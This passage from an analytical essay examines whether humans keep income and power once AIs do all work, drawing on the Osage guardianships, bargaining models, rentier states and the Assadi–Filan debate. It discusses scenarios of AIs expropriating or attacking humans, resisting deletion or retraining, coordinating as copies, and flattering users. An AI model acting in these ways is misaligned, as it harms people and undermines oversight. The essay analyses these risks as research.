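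Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated among humans. But he guesses that a world in which AIs are technically aligned and all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good answer about income, at least for people who own something, but a weaker one about control. Kulveit has replied with the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for medieval kings, who had a large say in how to spend the money. Today's officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has hardly any say in how to spend them. An owner's profits could likewise arrive in an account that AIs manage for purposes the owner no longer understands.

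English kings lost their powers less gradually than the example suggests, partly through civil war and revolution, and one king was executed. The example shows that a title can outlast the power that went with it, but not that the kings failed to notice they were losing power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to gradual scenarios of this kind, in which each change makes the next one worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would interpret what was happening, form movements and push back, perhaps before the technology arrived. The lopsided votes against AI personhood in Tennessee and Oklahoma are a small example. But people have to push back while they can still affect the outcome, and they are more likely to do so in time if they understand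 how AIs are running things.

### AI advisers for small owners

Davidson proposes to address that problem by giving people truthful AIs that explain what is in their interests and invest for them. If such advisers worked, small owners might be better informed than ever before.

Someone with $10,000 in a company worth $100 billion owns a ten-millionth of it, so a mistake that costs the company $1 billion costs that person $100. It isn't worth spending a weekend reading the accounts to find the mistake, particularly since one small vote won't prevent it. If, for $1, an AI could read the accounts and vote on the owner's behalf, taking part would cost almost nothing. Ten million people with stakes of this size would own the whole company, and their AIs could help them act together.

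Human fund managers now cast most of these votes for small investors without knowing much about what they want. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, report that only 2 percent of eligible investors took part when the fund company Vanguard let them choose a voting policy. They propose that an AI learn each investor's views from interviews and past choices, then estimate how that person would vote. A fund would combine the estimates as

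S = v₁π₁ + v₂π₂ + v₃π₃ + …

where S is the estimated support for a proposal, v is each investor's share of the fund's money and π is the probability that the investor would vote in favour. Suppose three investors own 50, 30 and 20 percent of a fund, and the AI puts their chances of supporting a proposal at 90, 40 and 20 percent. Support is then 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.04, or 61 percent. The fund can cast 61 percent of its votes in favour, or go with the majority and cast them all.

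Fulay and colleagues recognise that investors who leave everything to an AI representative may lose the ability to judge for themselves. But people who never vote have little influence to lose, and an AI that explained its votes might get them interested. This argument is persuasive in the case of small investors today, but the AI representative is still a proposal. The evidence for it comes mostly from studies in which AIs predicted people's answers to surveys and policy questions, and some of those studies found the predictions were worse for minority groups.

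Owners would also need to know that their AI adviser was honest, and they could guard against dishonesty by using several advisers. If five advisers each have a 30 percent chance of missing a fraud and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about once in 400 cases. If all five run on the same model, they may miss it together 30 percent of the time. Owners as a group would therefore benefit from keeping several AI developers in business, even if one of them made the best adviser.

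People may not want the truth, however. Davidson also tries to construct the strongest case for gradual disempowerment. In it, people come to prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term dangers, and only a shrinking minority insists on truthful ones. This seems at least as likely as a technical failure, since many people already choose news that agrees with them.

Advice also can't replace legal power. Even if all holders of Anthropic's Class A shares had perfect advisers and voted the same way, the founders could still outvote them.

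### The Osage and their guardians

The Osage, a Native American nation in Oklahoma, had a large income from property in the 1920s and very little control over it. When they had to divide their land among individuals in 1906, Chief James Bigheart insisted that the nation keep shared ownership of the oil and other minerals underneath, according to the Osage Nation's *Reign of Terror*. Each enrolled member received a *headright*, an equal share of the mineral income.

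According to Shortform's summary of David Grann's book *Killers of the Flower Moon*, the Osage nation's income in 1923 was more than $30 million. Divided among 2,229 headrights, that was over $13,000 each, or well over $180,000 in today's money. Members could not sell their headrights, which is the protection Growiec and colleagues want for basic capital.

In 1921 Congress required courts to appoint a guardian for every Osage of half or more Osage descent until that person demonstrated "competency". The guardians were local white lawyers and businessmen, according to the history website Osage Culture. They managed their wards' royalties and could decide what the wards spent.

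The ban on sales kept headrights off the market but didn't protect their owners' income or lives. Many guardians stole from the people they were supposed to protect. Marketplace's *How government-mandated “guardianship” enabled the Osage murders* (2023) describes robbery "at industrial scale". Outsiders couldn't buy headrights but could inherit them, the American Bar Association explains. Some who married into Osage families murdered their relatives for the inheritance. DocsTeach, an educational website, puts the number of people killed for headrights at nearly 60. Other counts start at 24, and some investigators suspect hundreds.

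The position of the Osage was in many ways like that of owners in an automated economy. They had a legal right to an income that didn't depend on their own work, other people managed it, and they couldn't easily dismiss a bad manager. Judges, prosecutors and others who should have checked the guardians often belonged to the same small community that was profiting from the guardianships.

But the Osage did not lack judgement. Congress presumed them incompetent because of their ancestry, and many knew that their guardians were robbing them. The guardians also wanted the money for themselves, which an AI manager might not. And the Osage were a few thousand people under laws that outsiders wrote, while humans in Filan's scenario would start out in control of the law.

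The case is therefore poor evidence about whether owners could understand what AI managers were doing, but much better evidence that understanding is not enough. Even if a truthful adviser had told an Osage family how much its guardian was stealing, the family would still have needed a court to remove him.

Changes in the law helped. In 1925 Congress stopped people who weren't Osage from inheriting headrights from members of half or more Osage descent. Headrights still pay out every quarter, although outsiders hold some of them. The federal government had held the mineral estate in trust throughout, and in 2011 it paid the Osage $380 million to settle claims of mismanagement.

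## What humans could bargain with

The Osage had to wait for Congress to change the laws that let their guardians rob them, and they had little to withhold if Congress refused. Human owners in an automated economy could be in a similar position if AIs, or the few people who controlled them, wanted to change the terms. The outcome would depend largely on how well each side could manage without the other.

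### How fallbacks divide the gains

Suppose humans and AIs can produce 100 units a year together. AIs could produce 90 without humans, and humans could produce 2 without AIs. These amounts are their *fallbacks*, what each side gets if they fail to agree. Neither will accept less than its fallback, so they can bargain only over the remaining 8.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a way to work out how two parties would divide such a surplus. If humans get x and AIs get the rest, Nash's solution is the x that maximises

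(x − 2) · (100 − x − 90)

which is the humans' gain from the agreement multiplied by the AIs' gain. The answer is 6, because humans get their 2 plus half of the 8. The AIs get 94.

| AIs could make alone | Humans could make alone | Surplus from agreeing | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 48 | 26 |
| 90 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| 98 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 90 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

If the AIs could make 98 alone, humans would get only the 2 they could make for themselves. Humans could improve their position by becoming more self-sufficient, as in the last row, or by making the AIs worse off without them.

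The split may not be equal. The side that can wait longer can usually hold out for more, which puts humans at a disadvantage because they have to eat. If the AIs took three quarters of the surplus of 8, humans would get 4. The model also treats each side as a single party. If AIs competed with one another, a human with something useful to sell could let them bid against each other.

In the version where AIs are owned, they don't bargain for themselves. The people who control them bargain with everyone else, but the arithmetic is the same.

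### Why secure property matters more

People with secure property rarely have to bargain like this. A pensioner receives dividends because the law entitles shareholders to them, regardless of what the company would lose by stopping. In the paid-AI version of the invented economy, humans receive 400 a year from what they own. If their property is secure, that income doesn't depend on how much they could make alone.

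Property also strengthens an owner's bargaining position, but only if other people and AIs respect it. Suppose the AIs need human-owned land and machines to make 40 of the 100. If they can't use that property without permission, they can make only 60 alone, and humans get their fallback of 2 plus half of the remaining 38, or 21. If the AIs can take the property and make 98 alone, humans get only the 2.

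Fallbacks therefore matter most when the rules are open to renegotiation. A country might write a new constitution, or AIs might gain enough influence to demand different taxes. Owners who had never needed to bargain would then have to, and their bargaining power would depend on how much others needed them.

### What humans could withhold

| What humans could withhold | How easily others could do without it |
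|---|---|
| Labour | Very easily, under full automation |
| Land | With difficulty once good sites run out, unless they seize it |
| Machines and other capital | Within a few years, by building more |
| Spending | Easily, if producers can sell to other buyers |
| Votes and legal consent | Only by changing or ignoring the law |
| Peaceful cooperation | It depends on how well they can prevent disruption |

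Labour is the main thing most people can withhold today. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the example of software companies that offered large salaries, free meals and laundry to attract scarce programmers. Under full automation, a company would lose nothing when a human worker left.

Land and capital have different weaknesses as sources of bargaining power. If humans owned a third of all machines and switched them off, AIs that reinvested a 10 percent return could make up the loss in a little over four years. They couldn't replace land by reinvesting, but land is easier to seize than capital. Garfinkel (2021), in *Is Democracy a Fad?*, explains that a government can divide up a large estate more easily than a car factory, and that a manufacturer can threaten to build the next factory elsewhere, which a landowner can't do.

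Refusing to spend gives people limited leverage, because they can withhold only the money they have, which depends on what they own. If income in the invented economy followed today's ownership of shares, the poorest half would receive 10 of the 1,000, so a boycott by all of them would cost sellers at most 1 percent of their sales. A boycott by rich owners would cost sellers more, but if the owners put the unspent money in a bank, the bank could lend it to someone else to spend.

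AIs that wanted to own land or enforce contracts would need humans to change the law, and humans could ask for a permanent share of AI wages in return. But once humans had granted those rights, they would have less to offer if the AIs later wanted to stop paying. Votes would give humans more lasting leverage because people can use them at every election, but that leverage would be weak if officials and police no longer acted on the results.

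### Did democracy spread because workers were needed?

Working people in many countries won the vote during or soon after industrialisation. If they won it because the rich needed or feared them, they might lose it once neither was true.

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that Britain, France, Germany and Sweden gave more people the vote mainly because of the threat of revolution. When the British prime minister Earl Grey introduced electoral reform in 1831, he said his aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

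The rich could have offered money instead of votes, but they might have stopped paying when the danger passed. Suppose poor people have 10 a year and expect 15 a year after a revolution. Whenever a revolution threatens, the rich can afford to give them another 10. If the threat arises in one year out of ten, the poor average only 11 a year, so they are better off revolting. If it arises in seven years out of ten, they average 17 and have no reason to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude from their model that people who can rarely threaten a revolution need the vote more. They think this may explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party, introduced a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote.

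By this logic, people who have leverage now and expect to lose it should ask for lasting institutions as well as payments. But the model does not allow for the vote being taken away again. France gave all men the vote in 1848, took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson note that taking the vote away becomes harder once people have formed parties. That may be less true if a government can suppress those parties without human help.

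Garfinkel gives other reasons why industrialisation helped democracy. Urban crowds could organise more easily than scattered farmers, and governments needed ordinary men for mass armies. Employers also benefited from an educated workforce, so taxes for schools weren't a pure loss to them. Full automation would end the need for human workers and soldiers, and machines might suppress protests more effectively than people can.

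Owners might also have more to fear from voters. Trammell thinks redistribution would be easier after full automation, partly because people would see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. Garfinkel also expects voters to demand more redistribution, but thinks this would give owners a reason to resist democracy. Both could be right, so it would matter a lot whether voters still controlled the government when wages disappeared.

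*The Intelligence Curse* extends the argument to schools, roads and courts. Governments build these partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If governments got their revenue from AI companies instead, spending on citizens would do little to raise it, and competition with other countries might push them to spend on AI. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, company taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of the average government's revenue in 2022, so most of these governments still depend heavily on other taxes.

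It isn't settled that fear of revolt was the main reason countries became democratic. Von Knebel (2026) reviews the research in *Tearing at the Seams?* and doubts it, partly because countries where many citizens own guns aren't noticeably more democratic. That is weak evidence, since crowds and strikes can threaten a government without many guns. Von Knebel puts more weight on growing equality, the need for educated workers and the need for soldiers, and notes that most European laws granting universal suffrage came around major wars. If von Knebel is right, the outlook is worse, because full automation would remove the need for both workers and soldiers.

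Garfinkel thinks a major decline of democracy is more likely than not, though perhaps over several centuries, partly because democracy was rare before the last two hundred years. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as an unlikely but very bad outcome. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, thinks growth and capable governments may soften the effects in advanced democracies. Nobody has observed a democracy without useful workers, so these judgements depend on how far the historical record applies to one.

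### Support for people who don't work

Rich countries already spend a great deal on people whose labour has little market value. Trammell and Ho point to the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, and argue that such support could continue indefinitely. If one rich person cheats on their taxes, the others pay for courts and police that punish the cheat. They keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped, so the support does not depend on the recipients being useful.

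People today can receive support without working, but they live among many people who do work. Workers vote for pensions partly because their parents receive them and because most workers expect to be old one day. That support would face a harder test if nobody's labour mattered and the people paying for it never expected to need help.

Trammell and Ho also say the arrangement could fail if a shock changed what the rich expect of each other, or if the rich renegotiated and left everyone else out. An arrangement in which robot owners simply expected each other to give to the poor could last in theory, but Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

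### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel suggest that people could have power by being "sufficient for destruction" even if they are no longer necessary for production. In the bargaining example, suppose human sabotage would reduce what the AIs could make alone from 98 to 88. Humans would then get 7 instead of 2. If the fight would also destroy half of the humans' own 2, they would still get 6.5.

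The threat has to be believable. Humans wouldn't gain much by threatening to destroy power stations they needed to stay alive. The other side would also try to defend itself. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance to detect nearly all serious plots and cheap drones to defeat armed uprisings. They add that even if a revolt won concessions, the government could go back on them later.

A power to destroy spreads danger as well as influence. Trammell and Patel imagine a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay $100,000 a year. If all 8 billion people could release such a virus and one in a million did, there would be 8,000 attacks. Trammell and Patel therefore hope for a weaker power, enough to give people a say in the law but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this to going to the gym, since people who no longer get exercise from their jobs can still arrange to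 stay fit.

The government could give each citizen some valuable equipment fitted with the kind of off switch that Trammell and Ho imagine. Citizens could then stop their machines as striking workers withdraw their labour and, like strikers, they would lose income during the stoppage.

Suppose the people who control the AIs could make 98 units without everyone else, and citizens are then given switches that can stop the equipment making 20 of those units. The controllers could then count on only 78 without a deal, and the citizens would get 12 instead of 2. People can quickly undo the damage from a switch that only stops machines, unlike the damage from a virus.

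The switches might not stay effective. If companies built all new equipment without them and the economy grew 10 percent a year, the equipment with switches would produce only about 3 percent of output after 20 years, and the citizens' bargaining share would fall to 3.5. Governments would have to keep fitting switches to new machines, which powerful owners would probably oppose.

These switches could also be very dangerous. Trammell and Ho acknowledge "immense risks" in fitting destruction mechanisms to critical infrastructure and offer the idea mainly to show how far direct control could go. A hacker or foreign government might trigger many switches at once, and a criminal could force an owner to use one. Limiting each switch to a temporary shutdown and leaving out hospitals and water supplies would reduce these risks, but would also reduce the owners' leverage. Trying ordinary voting shares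 and strong courts first would be sensible.

### States that live off oil

Some governments already get much of their income without relying on their citizens' work. Political scientists call them *rentier states*. The *resource curse* is the idea that natural resources make a country worse off. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar but stronger effect, because AI can also replace the soldiers and officials that an oil state still needs.

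The Democratic Republic of Congo is among the worst cases. It has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But these minerals don't yet produce income, and the country has had long wars. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes research by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that conflict and weak institutions make countries dependent on resources in the first place.

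Norway is the best-known success among oil-rich countries. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and working courts, so voters could insist on a share. The country saved much of the money in its national fund. But oil supplies only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and Norwegians still work and pay taxes. Norway therefore shows that good institutions can survive a large income from oil, but it doesn't show that they would survive if human workers were no longer useful.

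The Gulf monarchies are closer to the scenario, because foreigners do most of the work in several of them. The ruling families could have kept nearly all the oil money, but Eibl notes in *Why are there different welfare states in the Middle East* that the Gulf's oil-rich states with few workers of their own all built generous welfare systems. Citizens get these benefits because they are citizens, while the foreign workers who keep the economy going have very little political power. So being needed doesn't by itself give people power, especially when employers can replace them and the government can send them home.

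In *From Rents to Welfare*, Eibl and Hertog (2023) ask why some oil rulers share the money with their people and others don't. They compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had oil income slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

At first Oman's ruler didn't share either. Sultan Said spent 75 percent of the 1968 budget on defence and 0.8 percent on education, and told British diplomats that Britain had lost India by educating its people. A left-wing rebellion then threatened to spread across the country. His son Qaboos overthrew him in 1970 with British support and began building schools and clinics to win people over. Oman had 3 schools in 1970 and 68 by 1973.

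Eibl and Hertog find a similar pattern worldwide. In oil-rich countries where a mass movement tried to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment was about 15 percentage points higher over the next 15 years than in comparable oil states without such a threat. Separatist movements had no such effect, and neither did threats to the central government in countries without oil. This supports the claim that disruption gives people leverage, though the rulers also increased repression.

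Oman's rebels had lost by 1976, but the government has kept providing generous services. Eibl and Hertog think welfare systems last partly because cutting them could give an opposition something to organise around. If they're right, people who win support during the transition to full automation might keep it, unless new technology makes opposition hopeless. Oman's generous services also contradict Irwin and colleagues, who use the resource curse to argue for their token tax and describe most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty.

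How much rulers share may matter too. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that handing over a large part of the oil wealth can prevent conflict, while handing over a small part can trigger it. They find that direct payments to people prevent conflict most effectively.

*What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross, 2015) reviews hundreds of studies and finds strong evidence that oil helps autocracies survive, mainly since the 1970s. Between 1960 and 2008, no autocracy with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico became a lasting democracy. The evidence is mixed on whether oil weakens existing democracies.

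Critics doubt even the effect on autocracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found no resource curse in data from 1800 to 2006, though Andersen and Ross dispute their study. Bad government might cause dependence on oil, as the critics suggest. But Ross replies that bad government usually scares away investors and reduces drilling, which would hide a curse rather than create the appearance of one. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the political curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil, and the United States and Canada remained democratic while resource income helped them industrialise.

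These studies give people in established democracies some reason for hope, and people in autocracies much less. People who want votes to protect their income after full automation would do better to secure voting rights beforehand. An economy with widely owned companies would also differ from an oil state, because shareholders would start with a legal claim of their own, while the government of an oil state usually controls the oil and can decide who gets the money.

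But even oil states have depended on human cooperation. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who explained the Iranian revolution of 1979 by pointing out that the Shah relied on oil money and had no independent social class on his side. Striking oil workers cut off much of that money, and the army finally declared itself neutral. Under full automation, a ruler in the Shah's position wouldn't need human oil workers or soldiers.

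## Whether human property would be respected

People with nothing to bargain with could still keep their property if everyone else had a reason to respect it. Assadi argues that AIs would have such a reason even if they were much stronger than humans and wanted nothing from them. This argument is important because the humans in Hanson's scenario, who live comfortably off their savings, would have no income if the AIs took those savings.

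*Expropriation* means taking property without the owner's consent or full payment, by force or by changing the law. Assadi argues that AIs would not expropriate humans for three reasons: AIs that own property benefit when property is secure, taking human property would make their own less secure, and they have no better rule to switch to.

### Why the other states don't seize Alaska

Everything in Alaska, excluding federal property, is worth about $1 trillion, or roughly $3,000 for each person in the other 49 states. Those states could take it, since they have more than enough votes to amend the Constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that they hold back partly because other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks the main reason is that everyone else would start to wonder whose property would be taken next. He pointed out on AXRP that people who expect to lose their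 restaurant tomorrow have little reason to clean its floors today. Taking Alaska's property would therefore soon leave people with less to buy and make what they own less secure.

Secure property is then a *focal point*, an arrangement that many parties settle on because each expects the others to, much as drivers keep to one side of the road. The parties don't have to like each other, be equally strong or share values. Assadi gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. It could work, invest and spend its money on paperclips, and would rebel only if it expected to get more paperclips that way.

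Respect for property doesn't seem to be a human instinct. Assadi cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who found that hunter-gatherers force successful hunters to share their meat and sometimes kill those who refuse. AIs could therefore adopt property rules without having human feelings about property. But the same evidence shows that groups go without strong property rights when sharing suits them better, so AIs might find reasons to change the rules.

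### How much fear it would take

Even a small fear of being next could outweigh the gain from robbing humans. Suppose property pays a steady income and AIs want a return r of 10 percent a year. If humans own a fraction h of all property, dividing it among the AIs raises each AI's holdings by h/(1 − h). If the seizure also creates a yearly chance p that an AI will lose everything, its property is worth only r/(r + p) as much as before. The gain and the loss cancel out when

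p = r · h/(1 − h)

| Human share of all property | Gain to each AI from seizing it | Yearly risk of being next that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 25% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 100% | 10% |

Seizing human property therefore becomes less attractive as AIs come to hold most wealth. When humans own 1 percent, a risk of one in a thousand a year is enough to make seizure a bad deal. The table leaves out the cost of seizing the property and any fall in investment afterwards, which would make seizure a worse deal.

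But the calculation can't show that the risk would rise at all. An AI that was sure the seizures would stop with humans could take part without worrying.

### Useless owners and obsolete AIs

On AXRP, Filan gave a reason why AIs might take humans' property and then stop there. Unlike Alaskans, who work, would fight back, and are much like other Americans, humans in an automated economy would do nothing useful. AIs could take property only from those who do nothing useful, so an AI that was still working would have no reason to feel threatened.

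Assadi replied that working AIs will expect to become useless too. He imagined three kinds of AI, from the least capable to the most. As technology improves, the least capable kind will one day have nothing to contribute but will still own what it has saved, which is the position humans were in. A rule that only workers may keep their property would therefore hurt anyone who expects to stop working.

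This reply is stronger the sooner AIs expect to become obsolete. With the same 10 percent return, an AI that expects to lose everything in 10 years gives up 39 percent of what its property is worth today, while one that expects to lose everything in 50 years gives up less than 1 percent. The fear of obsolescence therefore protects humans best when AI is improving quickly or AIs are very patient.

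AIs might also avoid obsolescence through upgrades. Assadi asked why humans couldn't be upgraded too, and Filan answered that engineers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, but nobody designed the human brain that way. Filan's answer seems right. An obsolete AI might also be content to pass its property to a more capable successor with the same goals. Neither kind of AI would have much to fear from a rule against letting useless owners keep their property.

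Some AIs might never become obsolete. Filan imagined that the most capable AIs do 60 percent of the work and weaker ones do the rest. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might respond to an attack on humans by going on strike or demanding higher wages. Filan pointed out that the stronger AIs could kill them and run more copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first, and that small, cheap models might always be the best choice for simple jobs. They agreed that nobody knows whether computers will be easy to destroy in such a world.

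Filan also raised the way humans treat pigs. People might stop killing weaker beings if they feared that stronger ones would copy them. Assadi replied that pigs can't understand an offer or return a favour, and that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them. But Filan noted that most of the people he knows who work on AI risk aren't vegetarians, even though they have thought about this. Worrying about setting a bad example doesn't seem to change people's behaviour much when the victims are clearly different from them.

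### Why an obvious dividing line is dangerous

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has explained why law can protect people with no power of their own. In her account, a very large group commits to defending any member against attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to win over most of this group, and each potential ally might report the plan. If the plan works, the robbers belong to a smaller group, which has just shown that robbing a minority is easy.

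Suppose 100 AIs are equally strong, and 60 of them rob the other 40. Any 31 of the 60 could then rob the remaining 29, so each robber has nearly an even chance of being robbed next. This gives the AIs a strong reason not to start robbing one another. But if they rob only humans, who have almost no power, all 100 AIs are still there afterwards to defend one another.

Grace therefore thinks the danger is greatest when an obvious line divides society. Each AI would then expect the others to take the same side, so joining in would be safer. The robbery would also look like a special case, so AIs would have less reason to fear another. She concludes that humans would be safer among a great variety of AIs and human–machine mixtures, and that separate laws for humans and AIs would be a terrible idea.

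Assadi agrees that dividing lines between groups matter but expects the one between humans and AIs to be weak. He argues that most natural divisions between groups don't lead to war, and that alliances might include both humans and AIs. He thinks denying AIs rights would do more than anything else to unite them, as slavery has united slaves. In 1804, after a slave revolt had won Haiti its independence, its ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French who remained there.

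Giving AIs rights would remove one difference between them and humans, but humans would still be biological and would still not work. This is the weakest part of Assadi's argument. Shared ownership might help. If humans and AIs held the same class of shares in the same companies, nobody could cancel the human shares without first creating a way to identify which owners were human, and AI shareholders would have reason to object to that.

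A few AIs might also try to rob humans even if most preferred not to. Filan suggested on AXRP that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of starting an expropriation, and that others would then have less reason to hold back. With 200 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would try is 63 percent. Assadi replied that the other AIs might police such attempts to protect the system. They would probably stop a single AI, but might not stop a large group acting together.

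### One AI, or many that act as one

Assadi concedes that his argument fails if a single AI becomes stronger than everyone else combined, which could happen in a software intelligence explosion. Economists describe that possibility with r (unrelated to the return in the earlier formula), the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Assadi gives roughly even odds that r has been above 1 in recent AI research, but he expects it to be lower in an explosion, when AIs would have to rely on existing chips and produce all their own data. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5 to 10 percent.

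The argument also fails if AIs can coordinate so well that they don't need property rights to keep the peace among themselves. Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would make this possible. Even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree because each hides its true strength, or because neither can commit to what it will do later. AIs might build a "treaty bot", a jointly designed AI that enforces an agreement, but one side could hide a flaw in it. Assadi also notes that neural networks are too opaque for AIs to prove their intentions by showing each other their code.

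Groups that coordinate better than others don't always rob them. Amazon has legal and software systems that a man selling ice cream on a beach may never understand, but it doesn't take his ice cream. This suggests that humans could keep their property without understanding everything AIs do. But the ice cream seller is also protected by a government that Amazon doesn't control, and humans might not have that protection from AIs.

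Copying makes the problem harder than either example suggests. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) note that millions of copies of one AI could act as a single decision-maker if they shared the same goals and could coordinate. They also think it plausible that the first AI of human-level ability would crowd out investment in others. Assadi's argument depends on there being many AIs that worry about each other, but an economy with a billion AI workers might contain only three or four separate decision-makers if a few companies trained all the models.

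### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein see a different reason for peace: humans and AIs could gain more from trading than from fighting. They begin with today's law, under which a company may delete or retrain an AI whose goals it dislikes. Such an AI has reason to resist, and humans who expect resistance have reason to act first. The table gives the payoffs in their model, with the AIs' payoff before the humans' in each cell.

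| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. So AIs do better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both end up with 1,000, although each would have had 3,000 if both had held back.

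A promise not to fight wouldn't solve the problem because, as Salib explained to Filan in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, no court would be left to enforce it after one side had destroyed the other. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as an hour of computing time in return for medical research. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side would have earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

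The argument depends on the assumption that both sides will wait for the trades, not on how many there are. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting, or counting later gains for less, would generally mean only that more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. If each trade is worth 0.06 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to exactly 5,000. With one trade a day, peace is therefore the better choice only if both sides discount the future by less than about 20 percent a year. With one trade a week, the limit is about 3 percent a year.

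Mutual attack also remains a stable outcome in Salib and Goldstein's final model. A side that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 if it attacks too and nothing if it doesn't. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by signalling that humans intend to cooperate.

The main difficulty for Filan's economy is that trade has to continue. Humans could sell land and other resources, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would keep the peace only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on AIs wanting human labour. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers, because people don't need those chips to live. An AI short of energy would do better to take the energy that people use and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

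Their argument therefore gets weaker as automation advances, whereas Assadi's is meant to apply once human labour is worthless. Trade might keep the peace while humans still have useful skills, and AIs' fear of one another might keep it afterwards, provided the AIs have accumulated property by then.

### War Communism and Japan's landlords

Assadi's main evidence that expropriation ruins economies is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy from 1918 to 1921. The government took over industry without compensation, seized grain from peasants and banned most private trade. Assadi said on AXRP that industrial output fell by 80 percent, the grain harvest by 40 percent and urban wages by about two thirds. Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60 percent of their people.

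Russia was also fighting a civil war in those years, after three years of world war. Foreign powers blockaded it, and for long periods the Bolsheviks' enemies held important coal and oil fields. Lenin restored private trade in 1921 and the economy recovered, but the main fighting had ended only a few months earlier. So it is hard to say how much of the collapse the attack on property caused. It surely caused some, since peasants had little reason to plant grain that the state would take.

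The peasants the Bolsheviks robbed grew the food, however, whereas humans in this economy would produce nothing. Japan's land reform after the Second World War is a closer comparison. Under American occupation, the government forced landlords to sell most of their rented land for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and passed the land on to the tenants who farmed it. Tenants worked nearly half of Japan's farmland before the reform and about a tenth afterwards.

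Japan's economy grew extremely fast in the two decades after the land reform, and investors didn't conclude that factories would be taken next. The reform took property from a class that lived on rent and gave it to people who worked, which is the division between owners and workers that Filan was worried about. It may have looked like a one-time event because an occupying army oversaw it and the new owners received secure titles. AIs could try to present the expropriation of humans as a one-time event too.

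### The Cherokee, the Tasmanians and British India

Assadi argues that even conquerors rarely take everything. He says the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles, and that the Mongols considered turning northern China into pasture until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax its people instead. But these conquerors spared people who could work, pay taxes or help them govern, and Yelü Chucai's argument would not have saved a population that produced nothing to tax.

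The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they had treaties with the United States and had adopted much of its way of life. By 1828 they had a written constitution, commercial farms and a newspaper. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia gave the land to white settlers by lottery anyway, and in 1838 soldiers forced about 16,000 Cherokee to leave for what is now Oklahoma. By a common estimate, about 4,000 died.

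Assadi blames the removal on President Andrew Jackson's racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out. He thinks it was a mistake even from the American point of view, because other nations learned not to trust American promises. The Seminole in Florida resisted removal in a war that began in 1835 and lasted nearly seven years, which gives his view some support.

But white Americans showed little sign of fearing for their own land. Federal land sales reached a record in 1836, six years after Congress passed the Indian Removal Act. The Cherokee had a recognised legal claim and won in court, but the people with the power to enforce the ruling didn't want to. The expropriation frightened other Native nations but hardly affected the property of the people who carried it out, because everyone could see whose land was at risk.

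Assadi treats Tasmania as the clearest case in which total expropriation may have been profitable. Tasmanians had been isolated for thousands of years, and British settlers had far better weapons. He writes that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. The historical record contradicts this. In the early 1830s, after years of fighting, the colonial agent George Augustus Robinson persuaded the surviving groups to move to Flinders Island. In 1846 some of them petitioned Queen Victoria about how officials treated them, saying that they had not been prisoners but had freely given up their country after defending it.

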